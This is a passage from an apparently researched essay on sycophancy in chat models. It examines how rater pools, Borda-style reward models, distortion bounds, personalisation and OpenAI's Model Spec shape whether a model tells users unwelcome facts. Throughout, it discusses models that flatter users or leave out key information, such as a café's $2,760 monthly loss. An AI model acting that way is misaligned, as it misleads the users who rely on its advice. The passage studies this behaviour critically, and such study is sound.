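A test based on tone would group the softened reply with the approving one. If sycophancy instead depends on what information reaches the user, only the last two replies are sycophantic, and this holds in every culture. Brown and Levinson's ranking fits this view well, because plain speech, friendly wording, apology and hints all deliver bad news, while silence withholds it. Cultures can choose among the first four without changing the news.

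Hints make this harder to apply. If the chatbot remarks that some owners like to go over their customer numbers with an accountant, one reader will take this as a clear warning and another as a pleasantry. So the standard has to be what the user understands, which a judge who sees only the reply can't observe. A blunt reply can fail by the same standard if it offends the user so much that she stops reading.

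The distinction also affects how to read preference data. Cheng and colleagues found that in comparisons of replies to advice requests, 38% of the preferred replies were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. These percentages don't separate courtesy from sycophancy. A rater who picks the gentler of two replies is rewarding courtesy if both mention the loss, but sycophancy if the gentler one leaves it out, whether or not the rater noticed the omission.

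### Advice about other people

Anyone can check the café's loss with a calculator, but many questions people bring to chatbots have no answer that can be checked that way. In one of ELEPHANT's disputes, an immigrant mother who relied on her daughter's English called the daughter "young and stupid" during an argument about birth control, and the daughter refused to help her. Reddit's readers sided with the daughter. People who believe that a child owes her parents help, whatever they say in anger, might well have sided with the mother. GPT-4o told each woman that she was not in the wrong. Both groups of readers could call that sycophantic, but they would disagree about which woman it should have corrected.

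For advice of this kind, there may be no culture-free standard of correction. One remedy that Cheng and colleagues tried supports this view. They trained copies of a small Llama model, each to favour a single value when judging everyday dilemmas, then repeated the two-sided Reddit test. The original model had cleared both parties in 69% of disputes. Training on honesty reduced this to 59%, on trust to 41%, on self-expression to 40% and on responsibility to 23%. The models became more consistent because each had been given a value to apply, but somebody had to choose that value. A developer who chose self-expression would probably give the mother and daughter different advice from one who chose responsibility.

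The information standard is still more useful here than this objection suggests, because moral questions involve facts. The man in Lagos who sent his parents the rent money still has to pay his landlord, and his wife will probably find out. A chatbot can mention both without ruling on what a son owes his parents. It can also tell him that many people would expect him to have asked his wife first. Leaving all of this out would withhold something he needs to know under almost any view of marriage.

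But a chatbot can't mention every possible objection, since somebody would object to nearly any choice. A rater in Ohio may want the reply to say that the couple should be saving for a home of their own, which the man in Lagos may find irrelevant. A rater in Lagos might want it to mention what his brothers are contributing. Whoever decides which considerations a good reply should raise is applying their own standard, even if the reply contains no judgement. A narrow rater pool could therefore do more harm by overlooking what a reply leaves out than by favouring a warm or brisk tone.

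## What a claim to reflect human preferences requires

Someone who says that a chat model reflects human preferences could mean any of these things:

- The raters are a representative sample of the people the model serves.
- Training combines the raters' preferences fairly.
- Each user gets the kind of reply that user prefers.
- People would endorse the model's idea of a good reply if they thought it over.

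Any of these can be true without the others, and researchers have proposed a different remedy for each. The remedies differ in how much they reduce sycophancy, but a fair sample, a fair vote and an accurate personal profile can all still reflect people's liking for flattery.

### Recruiting a representative sample

Researchers can get more representative raters by recruiting more broadly, as PRISM and Community Alignment did. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, go further and propose choosing raters from everyone an AI system will affect, using the methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people chosen to mirror a population. The people affected could also elect others to rate on their behalf.

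Recruiting a broad group of raters helps most by bringing in considerations that a narrow group would miss. González Barman and colleagues argue that individual raters don't need balanced views, because balance can come from combining raters who each take a clear side. This is plausible if raters can explain themselves, but in ordinary preference data they can only choose between the replies they are shown. Suppose a man asks about supporting his parents, and neither reply asks what his brothers contribute. A rater in Lagos who knows that this matters has no way to tell the model.

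The developer also has to decide whom the sample should represent. A sample of ChatGPT's users might include the man who sent the rent money to his parents but leave out his wife, who has to live with the result. Conitzer and colleagues would include her because the system affects her. This choice matters particularly for social sycophancy, because a reply that flatters one party to a dispute often does so at the expense of someone who isn't in the conversation and can't rate the reply.

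Even a perfectly representative sample of raters wouldn't remove sycophancy. Suppose a developer could ask all of humanity, and 55% preferred the reply that endorses a user's mistake. Under the same simplified assumptions as the earlier example with two groups of raters, a model that endorsed the mistake half the time before training would do so 73% of the time after training at strength 5, so it would favour flattery more strongly than the raters do. Forty people from one town who strongly dislike flattery would produce a less sycophantic model, despite representing almost nobody.

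### The voting rule inside a reward model

When raters disagree, training still has to give each reply a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, a reply's Borda count is its average win rate against the other replies to the same prompt.

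Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, every reply y satisfies

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(rater prefers y to z)

where z stands for the replies that y might face. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts, which gets larger as y's score does. A reply with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

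Suppose raters see three replies to the woman whose café would lose $2,760 a month. One is a plain correction that tells her about the loss. Another is a softened agreement that calls her plan promising and adds that margins in catering can be tight, which is too vague to tell her that she would lose money. The third is praise for her courage. Suppose 51% of the raters rank the correction first, the softened agreement second and the praise last. The other 49% rank the softened agreement first, the praise second and the correction last.

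| Reply | Against correction | Against softened agreement | Against praise | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Softened agreement | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | +0.71 |
| Praise | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

A majority of raters prefers the correction to either of the other replies, but softened agreement has by far the highest average because every rater prefers it to praise, while only a narrow majority prefers the correction to praise. The last column gives the scores that best fit these choices, with the correction set to zero. Under these scores, raters would pick softened agreement over the correction 67% of the time, but they actually do so only 49% of the time. If the chat model initially wrote the three replies equally often, training at strength 5 would make it write softened agreement 97% of the time.

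Praise affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. If raters compared only the correction and the softened agreement, the correction would win by 51% to 49%. Softened agreement takes the lead once praise makes up more than 2% of the replies that raters compare. A developer who collects comparisons of replies from a model that already flatters people could therefore reward softened agreement, even if most raters prefer the correction.

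Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. When a model writes the same answer in many slightly different ways, each version counts as another opponent and changes the average win rates. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others, but the developer still has to decide when two replies are alike.

How the developer records the votes can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers record only the majority's choice among several raters before they fit the reward model. Training then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. The correction wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Two companies with the same raters and replies could therefore train models that give the woman different advice.

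There is a case for using average win rate. Nobody ranks softened agreement last, while 49% of raters rank the correction last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours replies most people find acceptable over replies that divide them, and that its critics say it rewards blandness. A company whose model serves everyone may want a compromise on tone, but in this example the compromise leaves out the fact the woman most needs.

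Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% who want the correction pretended to prefer praise to softened agreement, the correction would have the highest average win rate, at 0.51, compared with 0.50 for praise and 0.49 for softened agreement. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might if their clicks were used in training.

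The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models score every reply with the same network, so they match Borda only approximately. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a simple reward model can even score one reply below another when every rater prefers the first.

### How much people care

A comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If reading about the grants lowers satisfaction by one point for each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by ten points for each of the other 20%, then mentioning the grants would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points. But the reply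 that mentions them loses 80% of its comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave them out.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction a model could have achieved to the average satisfaction it does achieve. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and each user chooses between replies according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. A number k describes how reliably users pick the reply they like better. At k = 5, a user picks a perfect reply over a worthless one 99.3% of the time.

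If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 at k = 5.

An example modelled on their proof shows why. Suppose a fifth of users get a satisfaction of 1 from one special reply and 0 from any other, while the rest get 0 from the special reply and 0.1 from any other. The special reply's average satisfaction is 0.2, and every other reply's is 0.08. But at k = 5, the small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one nearly cancel out, so every reply, including the special one, wins about half of its comparisons. The data therefore can't show that the special reply gives two and a half times as much satisfaction on average as any other.

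Standard preference training has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most about 6.4 at k = 5 if nothing holds the model close to its starting point. The usual penalty for drifting from that point can make the distortion far larger if the replies that raters compared differ greatly from those the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues say a reward model captures the tastes of a "mythical user", the imaginary person whose preferences would best explain everyone's choices.

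They find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best possible guarantee. It uses no scores and trains the model to write replies that win at least half of their comparisons against any rival model's. Without a penalty for drifting, the model would always give the café owner the correction. But all of these limits describe worst cases, and nobody has measured how much satisfaction real chat models lose this way.

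### Choosing a rule deliberately

Economists and political scientists have long studied how to combine conflicting preferences, a field called social choice theory. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, shows that no way of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. They don't recommend one rule for every purpose, but they argue that developers should deliberately choose a rule for combining feedback, since pooling it without thought amounts to choosing an obscure or flawed rule.

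One proposal is to have a jury rank the replies to each prompt and combine the jurors' rankings by a stated rule before any training. Another is to train a model that predicts how a rater with a given background would score a reply, then average its predictions over a simulated population that matches the real one. This second method could correct for a skewed rater pool without hiring more raters. But if the pool included only three Kenyans, the developer would be treating predictions based on very little data as the preferences of Kenyans.

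Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a different remedy, a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores, where a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking replies by the low end of the new model's ranges reduced this to 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

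A developer could use this method to find disagreement among raters without knowing who they were. But it may not reduce sycophancy, because the café owner's raters disagree more about the correction than about the other replies, so a cautious model might well choose softened agreement again.

All of these methods take the preferences they combine as given. Average satisfaction includes the pleasure of being flattered, so a model could have no avoidable distortion and still encourage the woman to sign her lease.

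### Giving each user their own preferences

A company could avoid combining preferences by giving different people different models. Conitzer and colleagues mention separate systems for each country as one option. Judging by the YouGov survey, that would leave most of the disagreement in place, since people differed far more within countries than between them. Fitting the model to individuals looks more promising.

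Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested whether reward models can adapt to a user's values and style preferences. They built 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values, drawn from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. They then had GPT-4o write replies to 24 prompts, varying both the values expressed and the style. For each pair of replies, each model had to pick the one that suited the user. Two of the six models tested were trained reward models, and the other four were general language models acting as judges.

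Given a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 42% with no information about the user. Given only the statements relevant to the prompt, the best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time. That figure partly reflects how the researchers built the test, because they kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under these easier conditions. Still, the results suggest that reward models can apply a stated preference but have trouble finding the relevant one in a long profile.

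That is a better result than Elle's, in which a short description of the respondent barely changed reward models' scores. A list of someone's opinions is probably much more useful to a model than their sex or income, which are only indirect evidence of those opinions.

When one reply had the user's preferred values and the other had the preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which mattered more, the models favoured the style by about 33 percentage points. A religious user who likes brisk answers might therefore get a brisk secular one. Without a user profile, all six models leaned secular, and most favoured long, formal and rather cold replies. The preference for cold replies doesn't fit the idea that reward models generally favour warmth, though the "warm" versions were GPT-4o's rewrites and may have read less naturally.

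The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Ghate and colleagues score a reply as correct if its stance matches the user's profile. That may be reasonable for a question about the importance of family, but the World Values Survey also asks about matters of fact, such as whether immigrants increase crime. A reward model that favoured whichever answer the user already believed would pass this kind of test by rewarding sycophancy. Ghate and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same techniques to push people towards particular ideologies.

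Real models already show a milder form of the problem. A profile of the user increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. One way to separate personalisation from sycophancy is to ask which parts of a reply the profile may change. The café owner's profile might show that she is religious, impatient and easily discouraged. A model could use that to choose its examples, its length and how gently to raise the problem, and still tell her about the $2,760 loss. If it leaves out the loss because of her profile, it has put her wish to hear good news ahead of her wish for the café to survive.

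She has both preferences, so an instruction to follow the user's preferences doesn't determine which one should govern the reply. Someone has to decide, and a record of her past clicks will probably favour the one that good news satisfies immediately.

### Standards people would endorse on reflection

A standard philosophical response to such conflicts is to ask what people would want after thinking it over. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes among aligning AI with people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, and the preferences they would have if informed and rational. Preference data mostly records people's choices. Because people would still disagree after reflection, Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Ali and colleagues conclude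 from this that the process for deciding whose values count matters as much as the values themselves.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target of AI alignment. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

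This proposal addresses sycophancy more directly than any sampling or voting method. An accountant who sees that a client's café will lose money is supposed to tell her, even if she would give a higher rating to an accountant who kept quiet. Most clients would accept that standard in advance, including those who would dislike the news.

Cultural differences are harder to settle this way, because roles also vary between cultures. People in Ohio and Lagos may have different ideas of what a good adviser says to a married man about his parents, and careful reflection might strengthen their disagreement. They could still agree on a procedure, such as having the model raise the considerations that people in the user's own setting would expect to hear, but someone would then have to find out what those considerations are.

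### A company asks the public

In August 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec (*Collective alignment*, 2025). The participants lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language.

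Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and gave their reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to cover different opinions on how best to answer. Participants also wrote their own criteria for a good reply. This took more thought than clicking a thumbs-up, and raters could express more disagreement than they can when choosing between near-identical replies.

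OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This last area matters for sycophancy because it involves how firmly a model should correct a user.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The model's rankings might therefore have matched the participants' because it had learned what people tend to like, even where the written rules gave little guidance. The participants also never saw the rules, so their choices can't count as an endorsement of them.

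OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the revisions included guidance on political content. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. It focused on preferences shared across the group and left disagreements among participants, including what it calls "cultural divides", for later research. The public therefore advised OpenAI, which kept the final decision.

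The project was also limited as a test of reflective endorsement because participants judged each reply in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and says better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate. Someone who ranks a comforting reply first might change the ranking after learning that the same rule would produce comforting replies that keep people from seeing a doctor.

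### What the October 2026 Model Spec changes

The later version of the Model Spec comes closer to endorsed standards, at least as written. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as saying its approach rests on "helping people pursue what matters to them". Among its values, honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that hid the café's losses would violate both values, however much the woman enjoyed the reply.

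A new part of the document explains how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. This personalisation can improve a reply if the model uses the history to work out the user's goals, but it can make the reply more sycophantic if the model uses it to work out which answers she likes.

OpenAI also added a default that models should follow relevant social norms, but the word "relevant" leaves open which culture's norms apply. A user in Tehran who writes in English to a model developed in San Francisco could reasonably expect more than one set of norms to apply. At the same time, OpenAI retired much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, so raters, AI judges and user feedback may now have more influence on tone.

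In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. If that is right, the Spec is least helpful where cultures are most likely to differ, such as on how much an adviser should say about a user's family. OpenAI also says its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Even a well-chosen standard can't make a model's behaviour reflect anyone's considered preferences until training makes the model follow it.

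### Whether developers claim to represent everyone

Developers could object that they have never claimed to represent everyone, and this is largely true. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that InstructGPT followed the preferences of a specific group. OpenAI says in *Collective alignment* that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and that no one set of behaviours will ever suit everybody. It presents the Model Spec as a description of how the company itself wants its models to behave.

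Researchers also use "human preferences" to distinguish people's choices from those of an AI judge or a programmer's scoring rule. The phrase is accurate in this sense even if all the preferences come from forty contractors.

But OpenAI's public statements go further than its caveats. In the same 2025 document, the company says that the values and priorities its systems reflect have to be those of "all the people we serve". That is a goal, but OpenAI also writes that it believes its methods bring the Spec closer to "public preferences", based on about 1,000 people who read English. In March 2026, it described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. So at least one developer makes a general claim, though a hedged one. This isn't evidence of what other companies claim.

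Technical papers often imply that a model reflects the preferences of people in general without saying so. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat raters as interchangeable. The phrase "human preferences" likewise leaves out who the raters were. A reader who sees that a model "matches human preferences" can't tell whether these are the preferences of a few dozen contractors or of people in general, and will probably assume the latter.

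How widely a claim about human preferences must hold depends on what the writer concludes from it. Ouyang and colleagues could report that their raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 without assuming anything about the rest of the world. The claim must hold for people in general when a company cites "human preferences" as a reason to give everyone the same default, or when someone excuses a flattering chatbot by saying that humans prefer flattery. Excusing flattery this way requires evidence from many societies that people prefer it, and a further reason to think they are right to want it from an adviser.

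A more exact description than "human preferences" would include who made the judgments, what they judged, and who selected and instructed them. For InstructGPT, the description would be that about 40 contractors chose between replies to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's early customers. OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers and had told them to put helpfulness first. A reader in Lagos could use this description to judge how far the model is likely to share her idea of a good answer.
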